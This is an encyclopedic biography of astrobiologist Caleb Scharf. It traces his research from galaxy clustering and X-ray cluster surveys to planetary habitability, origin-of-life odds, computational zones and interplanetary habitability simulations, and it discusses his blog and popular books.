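# Caleb Scharf: astrobiologist and science author

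## Career from X-ray astronomy to NASA Ames

Caleb Scharf is a British-American astronomer and science writer. He is senior scientist for astrobiology at NASA's Ames Research Center in California and previously directed astrobiology at Columbia University in New York. Scientists know him for his papers on galaxy clusters, exoplanets (planets of other stars) and the conditions life needs. General readers are more likely to know his Scientific American blog or his popular books, from *Gravity's Engines* (2012) to *The Giant Leap* (2025).

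Astrobiology is the study of the origin, evolution and distribution of life in the universe, including the search for it beyond Earth. *Mapping the Historical Roots of Astrobiology* (Cowing, 2026) also includes life's potential future. The circumstellar habitable zone, one of the field's basic ideas, is the range of distances from a star at which water on a rocky planet's surface could stay liquid instead of boiling away or freezing. Scharf came to these subjects fairly late, after spending the first decade of his career studying the largest structures in the universe.

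### Mapping galaxies at Cambridge

Scharf became interested in the night sky as a boy in the English countryside, according to Nautilus' *Ingenious* (2013). He earned a physics degree at Durham University in 1989 and then a PhD in astronomy at Cambridge, with a thesis dated 1993. His publications from those years suggest that the thesis was about how galaxies cluster across the whole sky.

With Ofer Lahav and other Cambridge astronomers, Scharf described that clustering in spherical harmonics, which are standard patterns on a sphere that range from coarse to fine. Any map of the sky is a weighted sum of these patterns, and astronomers can compare the weights with those that a theory of the universe predicts. The group also counted galaxies in a cluster in the constellation Puppis, behind the crowded plane of the Milky Way. They found about half as many bright infrared galaxies there as in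 the better-known Virgo cluster.

In 1993 Scharf compared galaxies that the IRAS satellite had detected in infrared light with galaxies from visible-light catalogues. He estimated that the visible-light galaxies clump about 1.7 times as strongly as the infrared ones. Neither group is distributed exactly like the underlying matter, so cosmologists need to know how much each differs from it to estimate how much matter there is.

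Lahav and Scharf also tried a neural network on the problem, when such programs were a novelty in astronomy. They trained it on 48 simulated skies, 16 from each of three models of the universe, and tested it on 24 others. It correctly classified all eight of the purely random skies and seven of the eight from the standard cold dark matter model, but only three of the eight from a rival model with more structure on large scales. They then trained it on all 72 simulations and applied it to the real sky, which it classified as cold dark matter with 100 percent confidence. Surprised, they traced this result to a single simulation that happened to look very like the real sky. When they resampled the simulations to reduce the effect of such chance matches, the average result favoured the rival model, with 45 percent against 27 percent for cold dark matter.

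### Hot gas in galaxy clusters

Scharf did his postdoctoral work in Maryland, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and the Space Telescope Science Institute, according to InterPlanetary Festival's biography *Caleb Scharf*. There he moved from counting galaxies to studying the gas between them.

About 90 percent of the luminous matter in a galaxy cluster is gas at 10 to 100 million degrees. Electrons in gas that hot give off X-rays as they swerve past atomic nuclei. A more massive cluster is brighter in X-rays because it holds more gas, and its stronger gravity also compresses and heats that gas more. Temperature grows roughly as mass to the power of two thirds, so a cluster twice as hot as another has nearly three times the mass. X-rays are also a good way to find clusters, because the emission depends on the square of the gas density and a real cluster therefore stands out sharply. In visible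 light, unrelated galaxies along the same line of sight can look like a cluster.

Luminosity and temperature go together, and theorists had a prediction about how the relation between them should change over time. If gravity alone governs the gas, and the universe contains enough matter to halt its own expansion, clusters should have grown quickly in the recent past and the relation should have shifted noticeably since redshift 0.5. (Redshift measures how far cosmic expansion has stretched an object's light. Light from redshift 0.4 set out more than four billion years ago.)

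In 1997 Mushotzky and Scharf tested this in *The Luminosity-Temperature Relation at z=0.4 for Clusters of galaxies*. They took 38 clusters at redshifts between 0.14 and 0.55 from the public archive of ASCA, a Japanese X-ray satellite, and compared them with nearby clusters, 102 in all. Observers had preferred bright targets, so the archive contained almost no faint distant clusters. Mushotzky and Scharf therefore limited their statistical test to a narrow range of luminosity where 39 near and distant clusters overlapped, and found no significant difference. At a fixed luminosity, the average temperature could have changed by only about 10 percent since redshift 0.4.

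They offered two explanations. Something, perhaps exploding stars, might have heated the gas before gravity gathered it into clusters. Or the universe might contain so little matter that clusters had mostly stopped growing long ago. They could not tell from the data which explanation was right. The result also depended somewhat on assumptions, and a small but significant change did appear when they used a different value for the slowing of cosmic expansion. They also could not reject one model in which the relation shifts modestly, although it fitted the data poorly.

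Later work supported the finding in a weaker form. *X-ray temperature and morphology of z>0.8 clusters of galaxies* reports minimal or no change even beyond redshift 0.8. *Evidence for line-of-sight structure in a comparison of X-ray and optical observations* (2007) instead adopts a formula in which clusters of a given temperature were brighter in the past, and finds it consistent with the data. But the difference is small. In today's standard cosmology, the formula makes a cluster at redshift 0.4 about 23 percent more luminous at a fixed temperature, or about 7 percent cooler at a fixed luminosity, which is within the limit Mushotzky and Scharf had set.

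The archive lacked faint, distant clusters, which Scharf was already helping to look for. An earlier survey had found fewer very luminous clusters at high redshift than nearby, but almost nobody had traced ordinary clusters that far. The Wide-Angle ROSAT Pointed Survey (WARPS) was designed to do so using existing images from ROSAT, a German-led X-ray satellite. Astronomers had pointed ROSAT at thousands of targets, and each image also captured the surrounding sky. In *The WARPS X-ray survey of galaxies, groups and clusters*, Scharf, Jones and colleagues began with 91 images aimed mostly at stars and active galaxies. They cut out the central target and searched the rest of each image. They avoided images aimed at bright clusters, partly because clusters tend to lie near other clusters, which would have skewed the count.

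Standard software looked for points of light and could miss a dim, spread-out glow. The WARPS team used a method that one of its members, Harald Ebeling, had developed. A program divides the image into cells, one around each X-ray photon, each covering the area closer to its own photon than to any other. The cells are smaller where photons are closer together, so the inverse of a cell's area, corrected for exposure time, measures the local brightness. The program compares the cell sizes with those expected from randomly scattered photons, sets a background level, and joins neighbouring cells brighter than that level into sources. It then estimates the background again without those sources and repeats the process, usually about six times. The team had to assume a shape for the sources only afterwards, when working out how much light had fallen below the threshold.

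In 17.2 square degrees of sky, Scharf and colleagues found between 2.8 and 4 extended objects per square degree. A conventional search of the same data found one or two fewer per square degree, so the older method had been missing a substantial share of them. In *The WARPS survey for faint Clusters of Galaxies*, Jones, Scharf and colleagues reported an early batch of objects ranging from a single nearby galaxy to a known cluster with two parts that were probably merging.

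After follow-up with optical telescopes, Perlman's *The WARPS Survey* listed 34 clusters from the first phase, out to redshift 0.75. By 2000 the survey had reached about 150 clusters, according to the review *Cluster Surveys*, with no sign that the number of ordinary clusters at a given luminosity had changed since redshift 0.83. The relation between luminosity and temperature had also held steady. The survey also found an unusually luminous cluster at redshift 0.89, reported in *Discovery of a very X-ray luminous galaxy cluster at z=0.89*.

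### The glow around 4C 41.17

By 2003 Scharf was at the Columbia Astrophysics Laboratory, studying a much earlier period of the universe through the radio galaxy 4C 41.17. The black hole at the galaxy's center drives jets of particles that emit radio waves. The galaxy has a redshift of 3.8, so its light left when the universe was 1.6 billion years old. It seems to lie in a cluster that was still forming.

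NASA's Chandra X-ray telescope observed the galaxy 4C 41.17 for about 42 hours in September 2002. In *Extended X-ray emission around 4C 41.17 at z=3.8*, Scharf, Smail and colleagues reported a bright point at the galaxy's centre, surrounded by a diffuse glow about 330,000 light-years across. The evidence was thin in one sense, because the glow amounted to 200 photons, of which about 75 were background.

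Scharf and colleagues argued that the glow did not come mainly from hot gas, the obvious candidate because it fills nearby clusters. The spectrum had too many high-energy X-rays for gas at any plausible temperature, and gas could account for at most 3 percent of the luminosity. After correction for distance, the glow was also about 100 times brighter per patch of sky than the gas in the brightest nearby clusters. Its shape roughly followed the radio emission.

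They proposed inverse Compton scattering instead. In this process, an electron moving at nearly the speed of light strikes a low-energy photon and boosts it to X-ray energies. The jets supply the electrons, and some of the photons would come from the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Its energy density at redshift 3.8 was about 530 times today's. The team estimated that scattering of these photons could explain no more than 40 percent of the glow, and that infrared light from warm dust around the galaxy would have to supply the photons for the rest. This division is the least certain part of the argument, because it depends on the strength of a magnetic field that nobody had measured directly. If the field is weaker than they assumed, the background radiation could account for more of the glow.

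*CMB-induced radio quenching of high-redshift jetted AGNs with highly magnetic hotspots* (2017) compares the Chandra data with a simulated point source and confirms the glow, finding significant emission well beyond what a point source could produce.

The team was most excited about what the X-rays might do to their surroundings. They could strip electrons from hydrogen in the galaxy's halo, which would give a black hole a way to affect gas far outside its own galaxy, possibly even after its radio jets had faded. Theorists wanted a mechanism like this because gas in the largest galaxies in their simulations cooled too easily and formed too many stars. Scharf and his colleagues acknowledged that it was puzzling that 4C 41.17 was still forming stars very rapidly, despite several processes that should have slowed star formation. Scharf later wrote *Gravity's Engines* about how black holes influence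 everything around them.

### Columbia, Tokyo and New York

At Columbia, Scharf moved from studying galaxy clusters to studying planets and life. The university's astrobiology center was a consortium with two other New York institutions, NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and the American Museum of Natural History. It had 15 senior scientists and 50 personnel from physics, astronomy, Earth sciences, chemistry and biology, according to a NASA notice reproduced in *Caleb Scharf Joins NASA Ames Research Center As Senior Scientist for Astrobiology* (Cowing, 2023). As director, Scharf led Columbia's work on exoplanets and living environments, according to the Helix Center's biography *Caleb Scharf*. By 2022, when he won the Carl Sagan Medal for public communication, he was also a senior research scientist at the Columbia Climate School, according to Columbia University.

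NASA's staff page *Caleb Scharf* lists him as director from 2005 to 2022, but NASA's notice of his appointment gives his time leading the center as 22 years, which would put the start around 2000. The longer figure may count all his time at Columbia. The staff page is probably more reliable because it gives actual dates.

From 2015 to 2018 Scharf was also a global science coordinator for the ELSI Origins Network. The Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI) was part of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, which announced a US$5.6 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation to build an international network around the institute (Tokyo Tech, 2015). In ELSI's *Blog No.109* (2015), the astrophysicist Piet Hut explained that the network was needed because research on the origins of life was still a young and rather small field. The grant funded ten postdoctoral positions, nine workshops, four coordinators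 like Scharf, visiting fellowships and seed grants.

Scharf chaired the first workshop at the institute, in August 2015. Scharf (2015), in *Blog No.111*, recalled that two typhoons seemed to be heading for it and that 38 people came anyway. The participants then wrote a long joint document on the state of the field. The chemist Leroy Cronin and the researcher Olaf Witkowski helped write it, and both later wrote papers with Scharf on life and habitability.

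Scharf co-founded YHouse, a more speculative venture in New York, and was its creative director from 2016 to 2019. His biography there describes an interest in how awareness in living things and the evolution of a planet's biosphere affect each other, and in consciousness as a form of computation. His YHouse projects were "Protocell Evolution", "Biosphere Evolution" and "Sending Minds to the Stars". Information and mind had played little part in his astronomy but became central to his later books.

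### NASA Ames

NASA announced Scharf's appointment as senior scientist for astrobiology at Ames on January 6, 2023. He works in the center's Exobiology Branch, according to NASA's staff page, which lists his interests as habitability, the climates of rocky planets, the orbits of planetary systems, and machine learning in astrobiology. He divides his time between Silicon Valley and New York, according to his TEDxCambridge biography.

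Scharf's job includes leading research across institutions, as it did at Columbia. He and Michael L. Wong of Carnegie Science, a research institution in Washington, lead a team that won a five-year, $5 million NASA award to teach AI to detect signs of life, the website Astrobiology reported. In a paper on machine learning written for NASA-DARES 2025, the agency's exercise to plan its astrobiology research, Scharf called the search for life "a unique data challenge within modern science".

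## Research on where life can exist

The circumstellar habitable zone is usually defined by a single measure, a planet's average surface temperature. Earth easily meets this criterion, but its poles are frozen for most or all of the year, so it is only partly habitable by the liquid-water standard. Scharf studied this mismatch early in his work on habitability, and later studied the odds of life starting, the energy life can use, and finally whole planetary systems.

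### How much of a planet is habitable

*Habitable Climates* (Spiegel, Menou and Scharf, 2007) uses an energy-balance model, one of the simplest kinds of climate model, to calculate the habitable part of a planet. The model divides the planet into 145 latitudes from pole to pole. At each latitude it adds the sunlight that the surface absorbs, subtracts the heat that escapes to space and lets heat flow towards colder neighbouring latitudes. Ice reflects far more sunlight than open water, so a latitude that freezes absorbs less and cools further.

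They calculated three fractions from the results. The first is the share of the year that a given latitude spends between 0 and 100 °C, and the second is the share of the planet's surface in that range on a given date. The third, net fractional habitability, is the average over the whole surface and the whole year. Earth's net fractional habitability in 2004 was 85 percent based on temperature records, and 83 percent in their model.

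Spiegel and colleagues then changed how well the atmosphere carries heat. On a spinning planet the Coriolis effect deflects moving air sideways, so a faster spin leaves less heat flowing from the equator to the poles. They cut the flow to a ninth, which by a simple scaling rule corresponds to an eight-hour day. The model planet cooled for about 50 years and then froze over completely within a single year, ending at an average of about −73 °C, even though it received exactly as much sunlight as Earth. A calculation based on the global average leaves out rotation and would have classed both planets as habitable.

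Even with a normal spin, the model planet froze when it was moved 2.5 percent farther from the Sun. A more distant planet has both weaker sunlight and longer winters, so the researchers tested each change separately, and only the weaker sunlight froze it. The model probably makes such planets look more fragile than they are, because it leaves out the slow exchange of carbon dioxide between air and rock, which over millions of years can build up enough greenhouse gas to thaw a frozen world. The scaling rule for rotation is also crude, and more detailed simulations of slowly spinning planets did not clearly support it.

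About a decade later, Scharf returned to rotation with a much better model, ROCKE-3D, a three-dimensional climate model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies that includes a circulating ocean. In *Climates of Warm Earth-like Planets II* (2018), Jansen, Scharf and colleagues simulated a planet with Earth's continents at nine day lengths, from one Earth day to 256. At Earth's level of sunlight, 76 percent of the surface was habitable with a one-day rotation, 92 percent at 16 days and 71 percent at 256 days.

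Two effects explain the rise and fall. A slower spin lets the tropical circulation of air reach farther towards the poles and warm them. But once the day-night cycle lasts longer than a month or two, the dark side loses enough heat for land there to freeze. At 16 days, the poles are already warm and the nights are still too short for much land to freeze.

Jansen and colleagues suggested that there may be a "Goldilocks" zone for rotation as well as for distance. The evidence for a peak in habitability is fairly thin. The peak appears clearly only at Earth's level of sunlight, where it depends mostly on the runs with days lasting 16 and 32 Earth days. With 20 percent more sunlight, 98 percent of the surface was habitable at every day length up to 16 Earth days, which left little room for an increase. The decline at very long day lengths is more convincing because it appeared at all three levels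 of sunlight they tried.

Jansen and colleagues also found a possible danger in intermediate rotation rates. Rain removes carbon dioxide from the air by dissolving rock, and in the simulations it did so fastest on a planet that rotated about once every four days. With extra sunlight, the rate was roughly eight times that of a planet with a one-day rotation and normal sunlight. Tides from a star gradually slow a planet's spin, so a young planet might pass through a period when it loses its greenhouse gas quickly and freezes. The researchers held carbon dioxide constant in every run, so they did not see this happen.

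Other researchers have used the basic measure. *Fundamental Challenges to Remote Sensing of Exo-Earths* (2021) uses it to compare more than a thousand model climates, on the grounds that two planets with the same average temperature can differ in how habitable they are.

### The odds of life beginning

A planet can be habitable and still have no life. Scharf and Cronin (2015), in *Quantifying the Origins of Life on a Planetary Scale*, proposed an equation for the number of times life should begin on a planet. They modelled it on the Drake equation, a 1961 formula that multiplies a string of factors to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy might be sending signals. Theirs reads:

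N = N_b × (1 / n_o) × f_c × P_a × t

| Term | Meaning | Rough value for Earth | How well known |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of times life begins | 1 | At least 1 for Earth; exactly 1 is an assumption |
| N_b | Potential building blocks, here the atoms in the crust, ocean and air | 10⁴⁹ | Fairly easy to estimate from a planet's size and composition |
| n_o | Average number of building blocks in a minimal organism | 10¹¹, the atoms in a dried bacterium | Depends on a definition of life that nobody has settled |
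| f_c | Fraction of the building blocks available to life | 10⁻¹⁴, from the mass of life today | Partly open to modelling |
| P_a | Probability of assembly per year | 10⁻³² | Unknown; the value follows from assuming N = 1 |
| t | Time | 100 million years | A choice, roughly the period in which life may have begun |

On these figures, the young Earth had 10²⁴ bacterium-sized sets of available atoms. If each set gets one chance a year to start life, that makes 10³² chances over 100 million years, so each needs a probability of only 10⁻³² for life to begin once. Scharf and Cronin concluded that a planet is a "search engine" large enough to make up for very low odds.

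The argument is partly circular, though, because they obtained the probability by assuming that life began once in the available time. The equation therefore cannot show whether Earth was typical or extraordinarily lucky. They acknowledged this and said the equation was meant to focus discussion, not to predict anything.

Scharf and Cronin broke f_c into smaller factors: how much of the planet has habitable conditions, how many building blocks are dissolved or otherwise accessible, how many have access to energy, and how many earlier life has already used up. Climate models like the ones above can provide the first of these, but researchers have no comparable way to estimate P_a. In *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, Endres (2026) used information theory to estimate how hard it would be for a first cell to assemble. Endres found formidable barriers to this happening in the time available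 on the early Earth, but still regards the question as open. In *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life*, Juckett (2026) instead examines how much water would be needed to hold the ingredients for life to arise through chance chemistry.

Scharf and Cronin also suggested that life might be more likely to begin where neighbouring planets exchange material. Impacts on the young Mars threw rocks into space, and some landed on Earth, perhaps carrying molecules that Earth's chemistry had not produced. If each delivery multiplies P_a by a factor E, then n deliveries multiply it by Eⁿ. If each delivery doubles P_a, 100 of them multiply it by about 10³⁰, which nearly cancels the 10⁻³² in the table. But E is a guess, and the result is extremely sensitive to it. If each delivery raised P_a by 10 percent, 100 deliveries would multiply it by only about 14,000. It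 seems plausible that an exchange of molecules would help, but the equation does not provide a useful estimate of how much.

### Useful energy and computation

Life also needs energy in a form that can do work. Exergy is the most work an energy source can do in given surroundings, and starlight has more of it when the star is much hotter than the planet. In *Exoplanet Exergy*, Scharf (2019) calculated that the light of a Sun-like star carries about 24 times as much exergy as that of a very cool dwarf star. Most of that difference arises because hotter surfaces are brighter, and the much closer orbit of a dwarf star's temperate planet compensates for this. The remaining difference is about 7 percent in how efficiently life could turn light into work. Scharf thought this might matter to a biosphere that was already close to collapse.

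The exergy limit holds whatever chemistry an organism uses. Scharf and Witkowski (2023) sought an equally general definition of habitability in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*. They started from the idea that life is fundamentally about information. A cell copies its DNA, reads it to make proteins and responds to signals from its surroundings. The information can persist even as the cell's materials change. They use the term "computation" for this rule-governed handling of information, and a computational zone is an environment where it can take place. The definition is appealing because it does not assume carbon or water, and because physics limits computation in every material.

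A computational zone requires capacity, energy and instantiation. Capacity is how many states matter can take to carry information, and how fast they can change. Energy drives the changes. Instantiation is a physical mechanism that works in the local conditions. A silicon chip presumably cannot work above about 1,410 °C, where silicon melts, but a mechanical computer made of tungsten could operate up to 3,422 °C.

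The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy requirement in 1961. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it leaves one possible state where there were two, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to take up the lost disorder as heat. The minimum heat is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, millions of times less than an ordinary computer uses. Because the limit is proportional to temperature, computing can use less energy in the cold.

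Scharf and Witkowski used this kind of energy accounting to check an estimate of how much DNA life on Earth transcribes, or copies into RNA. Earlier researchers had estimated that all living things together contain about 5 × 10³⁷ DNA bases. If cells transcribed all of them at once, the rate would be about 10³⁹ bases a second. At roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules per base, a figure that draws on the energy needed to build proteins, this would take 10²⁰ watts, or about a thousand times the sunlight that Earth's surface absorbs. Most DNA must therefore be idle at any moment. Scharf and Witkowski used the power consumption of single microbes to estimate that no more than a ten-millionth of DNA is active, and perhaps no more than a billionth. That lowers the global rate to less than 10³⁰ to 10³² bases a second.

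This usefully corrects a biological estimate, but we already knew that Earth was habitable. For other planets, the theory does little to narrow down where life might be unless one adds facts about life on Earth. By thermodynamics alone, the best orbit for computing with a Sun-like star's light is only 1.25 times the star's radius from its centre, where a planet would be at about 3,400 °C. Scharf and Witkowski present this as a theoretical maximum. They got roughly the ordinary habitable zone only after adding curves for how biological activity varies with temperature, with an optimum around 15 °C.

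It is also hard to say what counts as computation. Engineers could in principle use rising and sinking currents in a fluid to perform logic, and such currents occur even in the outer layers of stars. Cells depend on making ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, but Scharf and Witkowski doubt that this is computation. *Origins of life*, a 2025 paper on the field's main questions, still leaves open whether life must involve information processing. Computation may well be necessary for life, but that would not make every place that allows computation habitable.

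A narrower method is probably more practical for comparing actual planets. *A Terminology and Quantitative Framework for Assessing the Habitability* (2025) combines models of particular habitats with models of particular metabolisms, and applies them to cases such as the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. Computational zones are more useful in cases with no known biology to model, such as a Dyson structure, a hypothetical swarm of collectors that captures a star's entire output. A Dyson structure around the Sun at 17 °C could support at most about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second.

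Colder structures could do more with the same energy, so Scharf and Witkowski suggest looking for objects that glow in the far infrared and have no visible counterpart. Catalogues from IRAS, the satellite that provided the data on infrared galaxies Scharf used in 1993, still contain several dozen unidentified sources. The two concede that nesting one structure inside another to reuse waste heat may bring little or no benefit, which weakens the reason to build them.

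### Habitability for travellers

All of these measures apply to life that stays where it is. Scharf and Cronin had already criticised the Drake equation for not allowing for life spreading between planets. In a February 2026 preprint, Scharf addressed this with the interplanetary habitable zone (IHZ), a measure of how well a planetary system can sustain life that travels between its worlds. Universe Today introduced the IHZ to general readers by asking what happens to the "Goldilocks Zone" if life moves to neighbouring planets. In *The Giant Leap* (2025), Scharf calls the possible spread of life from Earth the Dispersal.

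At each distance from the star, the IHZ score has four terms:

IHZ = power + resources − radiation risk − delta-v cost

Delta-v is the total change of velocity a spacecraft must make on a journey, including take-off and landing, and is a measure of the energy needed. Scharf divides each term by its highest value in the system, so that none can exceed 1, and then adds up the scores of all the locations. The total is −1.14 for the solar system and −1.64 for Trappist-1, a small, cool star with seven closely spaced planets. When he scales Trappist-1 by the solar system's highest values instead, its total is about ten times lower than the solar system's.

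These totals probably do not mean much, and Scharf urges care in comparing them. The solar system's score is negative mainly because its outer planets are expensive and dangerous to visit. Removing Neptune would therefore improve the score, even though travellers do not have to go there.

In his second approach, Scharf simulated the travellers. He used Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft code, which he then checked, tested and modified. The simulation starts with 1,000 "agents" on Earth and advances in half-year steps. Its ten locations are the eight planets, the Moon and the asteroid belt. In each step, an agent collects resources and solar power, spends 5 units on survival, and may move, reproduce or die. Each agent starts with 80 units and can reproduce when it has more than 150. It dies if it runs out of units, and radiation can also kill it by chance.

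Each location has a resource weight. The baseline values are 0.5 for Earth, 0.6 for the Moon, 0.7 for Mars and 1.0 for the asteroids. With these weights, every agent stayed on Earth for at least 100 years.

This result follows from the decision rule in the appendix. For each location, the program multiplies an agent's expected income per step by 5, subtracts 3 points for every kilometre per second of delta-v and 50 times the radiation risk, and adds a random number. The agent goes wherever the score is highest. The Moon is as far from the Sun as Earth is, so sunlight and radiation don't affect the choice between them. With a basic mining rate of 8, the Moon's richer resources add 5 × 8 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 4 points. Escaping Earth takes 11.2 kilometres per second, which subtracts 33.6 points even before the landing is counted, so an agent would leave only if the random number were large.

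Raising the Moon's weight to about 0.75 was enough for agents to settle there within 100 years in most runs. By the same arithmetic, the gain is still only 10 points, so chance must make up the rest. Every agent gets a new random number at every step, so a larger population has more chances of producing an emigrant. This fits Scharf's observation that Earth's population had to grow before anyone left.

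The factor of 5 also matters because it amounts to counting only two and a half years of an agent's extra income. At baseline, the extra mining on the Moon would take 21 years to repay the cost of escaping Earth. More patient agents might leave much sooner.

When Scharf also raised the weight for Mars to about 1.5, most runs produced lasting populations on both the Moon and Mars after about 50 years. With the asteroid belt's weight at about 1.7, agents also settled there within a century. The order of arrival was sensitive to the weights. In one run with these values, agents reached Mars first and began to build up on the Moon only after 70 or 80 years. With the Moon's weight at 0.9, they reached the Moon after about 20 years and Mars after about 30. A steeper rise in cosmic radiation with distance from the Sun then delayed arrival at Mars and the asteroids by several decades.

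Trappist-1's planets are so close together that travelling between their orbits takes little delta-v, but agents still have to climb out of each planet's gravity, and Scharf assumed much more dangerous radiation from the star. When the agents started from the planet Trappist-1e, they were all dead within about 45 years. The last survivors were in a belt of asteroids or debris that Scharf had added to the system. When he halved the radiation risk from the star, the populations on the planets still disappeared, mostly because agents moved to the belt, where their numbers grew for at least 100 years. Astronomers have found no evidence that this belt exists, and Scharf concludes that without it, Trappist-1 looks like a poor place for a spacefaring species.

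He describes the resource weights as largely ad hoc, and for Trappist-1 as guesswork. The agents cannot plan, for example by going to the Moon as a first step towards the asteroids, and they do not compete with one another. Some other simplifications probably affect the results in predictable ways. Resources never run out, so an agent on Earth never has to leave in search of more. Agents cannot build shelters, which would matter most at Trappist-1, where halving the radiation risk was enough to prevent extinction.

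## The blog, the textbook and the first three popular books

Scharf did much of this research while writing for the general public. He started his blog, "Life, Unbounded", on Blogspot and moved it to Scientific American's new blog network in July 2011, as he announced in the post *Pastures New* (2011). It ran there until June 2020. In his farewell post, *Unbinding Life, Unbounded* (2020), Scharf counted more than 430 articles, about four a month, and admitted that he could not remember half of them. The Helix Center puts the blog's readership at over 400,000 a year but gives no source for the figure.

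Most posts were about planets, space missions, cosmology or the search for life, but he also liked odd questions. Scientific American lists one post on insects whose structures are visible from space and another on whether Pluto will be the solar system's last habitable world.

Two posts from May 2011, shortly before the move, show how he explains things. The first is about giant planets that orbit against the spin of their star. Naoz and colleagues had calculated what happens when two giant planets start on distant orbits that are steeply tilted to each other. Over a few hundred thousand years, the outer planet's gravity stretches the inner planet's orbit into a long, thin ellipse and tilts it. At the far end of the ellipse the inner planet almost stops, so a small tug can flip its orbit over. Scharf compared this to a skier teetering at the top of a hill, who could go either way. At the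 near end, the planet passes so close to the star that tides trap it in a small orbit. The analogy works well because it explains why such a weak pull is enough, which is the least obvious step.

The other post is about 55 Cancri e, a planet that one telescope had measured at 1.6 times Earth's radius and another at 2.1 times. At the smaller size, the planet would be almost as dense as lead. At the larger size, it would need a lot of water or gas, which is hard to explain at about 1,700 °C. Scharf wrote that chance would produce such a mismatch only about 0.3 percent of the time. He also reported the second team's suggestion that a deep atmosphere might make the planet look bigger in infrared light.

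His textbook, *Extrasolar Planets and Astrobiology* (2009), is for advanced undergraduates and new graduate students. Its publisher, University Science Books, describes it as more mathematical than any competing text, with exercises at the end of each chapter. It won the 2011 Chambliss Astronomical Writing Award, a prize for academic books. The American Astronomical Society announced the award in January 2012 and predicted that the book would become the standard text in its field (*Astronomers Honored for Excellence in Research, Instrumentation, Education & Writing*).

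### *Gravity's Engines*

Scharf's first popular book came out in the United States in August 2012 and in Britain that November. It explains how giant black holes at the centres of galaxies limit the number of stars that form around them.

Gas falling toward a black hole usually misses slightly and goes into orbit, where it settles into a flat disk. The inner parts of the disk move faster than the outer parts, so neighbouring bands of gas rub against each other. This friction turns motion into heat, and the gas spirals inward as it loses orbital energy. The inner disk can reach hundreds of thousands of degrees and outshine a hundred galaxies while consuming only a few times the Sun's mass each year. In the book, Scharf acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what causes the friction. Collisions between atoms are too weak, and magnetic fields may be the main cause.

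The energy can escape because the gas releases it before crossing the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. *Galactic Regulators* (Baggaley, 2012) reports a 2012 lecture in which Scharf said that black holes convert matter into energy fifty times more efficiently than nuclear fusion. That figure is near the upper limit, which applies to a black hole spinning almost as fast as it can. A black hole that does not spin is about eight times as efficient as fusion.

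Some of the energy leaves as light and some in jets. The rotating disk tangles magnetic fields, which drive narrow streams of gas outward at nearly the speed of light. The jets blow bubbles in the thin, hot gas around the galaxy. In Perseus A, the bubbles appear as dark cavities, and ripples spread from them through the surrounding gas and heat it. Gas has to cool before gravity can gather it into stars, so fewer stars form. Scharf told Baggaley that the ripples carry about the right amount of energy to explain how few stars are forming there.

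In *Masters of the universe*, published in New Humanist, Scharf explained that jets can also help stars form. Close to the black hole they drive gas away, but farther out, where they are slower, they may squeeze clouds until these collapse into new stars.

This heating was a brake that computer simulations of galaxies had been missing. It also fits the observation that a central black hole usually has about a thousandth of the mass of its surrounding bulge of old stars, which suggests that the two grow together. The astronomer Tod Lauer agreed with Scharf that galaxies would look different without this feedback, but told Baggaley that how it works was still "frontier research".

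In *Black Holes to the Rescue*, a Scientific American blog post accompanying the book, Scharf wrote that X-rays from the distant galaxy 4C 41.17 had convinced him that black holes hold back the growth of galaxies. His account was simpler than the one in his research paper. He attributed the X-rays to boosted photons of the cosmic background radiation, although the paper had estimated that these could explain less than half of the X-ray emission. He also left out the puzzle of the galaxy's rapid star formation.

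The boldest claim in *How Black Holes Shape the Galaxies, Stars and Planets around Them* (Scharf, 2012) is that black holes helped to make life possible. Scharf argues that a galaxy can have too much black hole activity or too little. Too much keeps the gas hot, so few new stars form to make the heavy elements that planets need. If there is too little, the galaxy might be full of massive young stars that soon explode and expose nearby planets to radiation, or its gas might not be stirred enough to form much at all.

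The Milky Way seems to lie in between. It still makes about three times the Sun's mass in stars each year, and about one in ten large spiral galaxies of its class has a feeding black hole at any given time. Our black hole is quiet now, but X-ray echoes from gas clouds suggest that the galaxy's centre was a million times brighter in X-rays 300 years ago.

Much of this link to life is speculative, and Scharf often words it that way. He thinks the Milky Way's central black hole, about 25,000 light-years away, has probably had only a modest direct effect on the solar system. He also says that something other than black holes may be changing galaxies like ours and feeding their black holes too. We know of only one galaxy with life, so we cannot check whether life is more common in galaxies like ours.

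The claim that our galaxy's black hole made Earth habitable is much less well supported than the general claim that black holes shaped the universe's galaxies. The best evidence that black holes limit star formation comes from huge galaxies and galaxy clusters. The Milky Way has almost no central bulge, and its black hole has only 4 million times the Sun's mass, against about 100 million for the one in neighbouring Andromeda. Scharf suggests that our galaxy may suit life because it never formed a colossal black hole, in which case the black hole may have helped life here mainly by staying small.

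Reviewers disagreed about the book. Chadha, in *Another side of black holes*, liked its colloquial style and called the link to life a "bold idea", but found some analogies odd or unnecessary. The astronomer Virginia Trimble was much harsher in her review, *Gravity's Engines* (2012). She enjoyed the opening account of photons travelling to Earth while life evolves there, but marked 20 outright errors and 69 smaller problems in 100 random pages. One example was a passage with lasers bouncing back and forth in a tube, when only their light does. She decided not to use the book in a course on black holes for non-scientists. Many of the quoted mistakes are about history or wording and do not affect the main argument, but 20 errors in 100 pages is a lot for readers who cannot spot them.

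### *The Copernicus Complex*

In his next book, published in September 2014, Scharf asks whether Earth and its inhabitants are special. He starts from the Copernican principle, the assumption that they hold no special place in the universe.

Scharf's first premise is that this assumption has served astronomy well. Copernicus moved Earth from the centre of the solar system, and later astronomers found that the Sun is one of some 200 billion stars in our galaxy, which is one of several hundred billion. In *Solar Complexus*, published in The American Scholar, the historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich objects to the usual version of this history because there is no evidence that Copernicus thought he was demoting Earth. But the principle can be useful whatever Copernicus believed.

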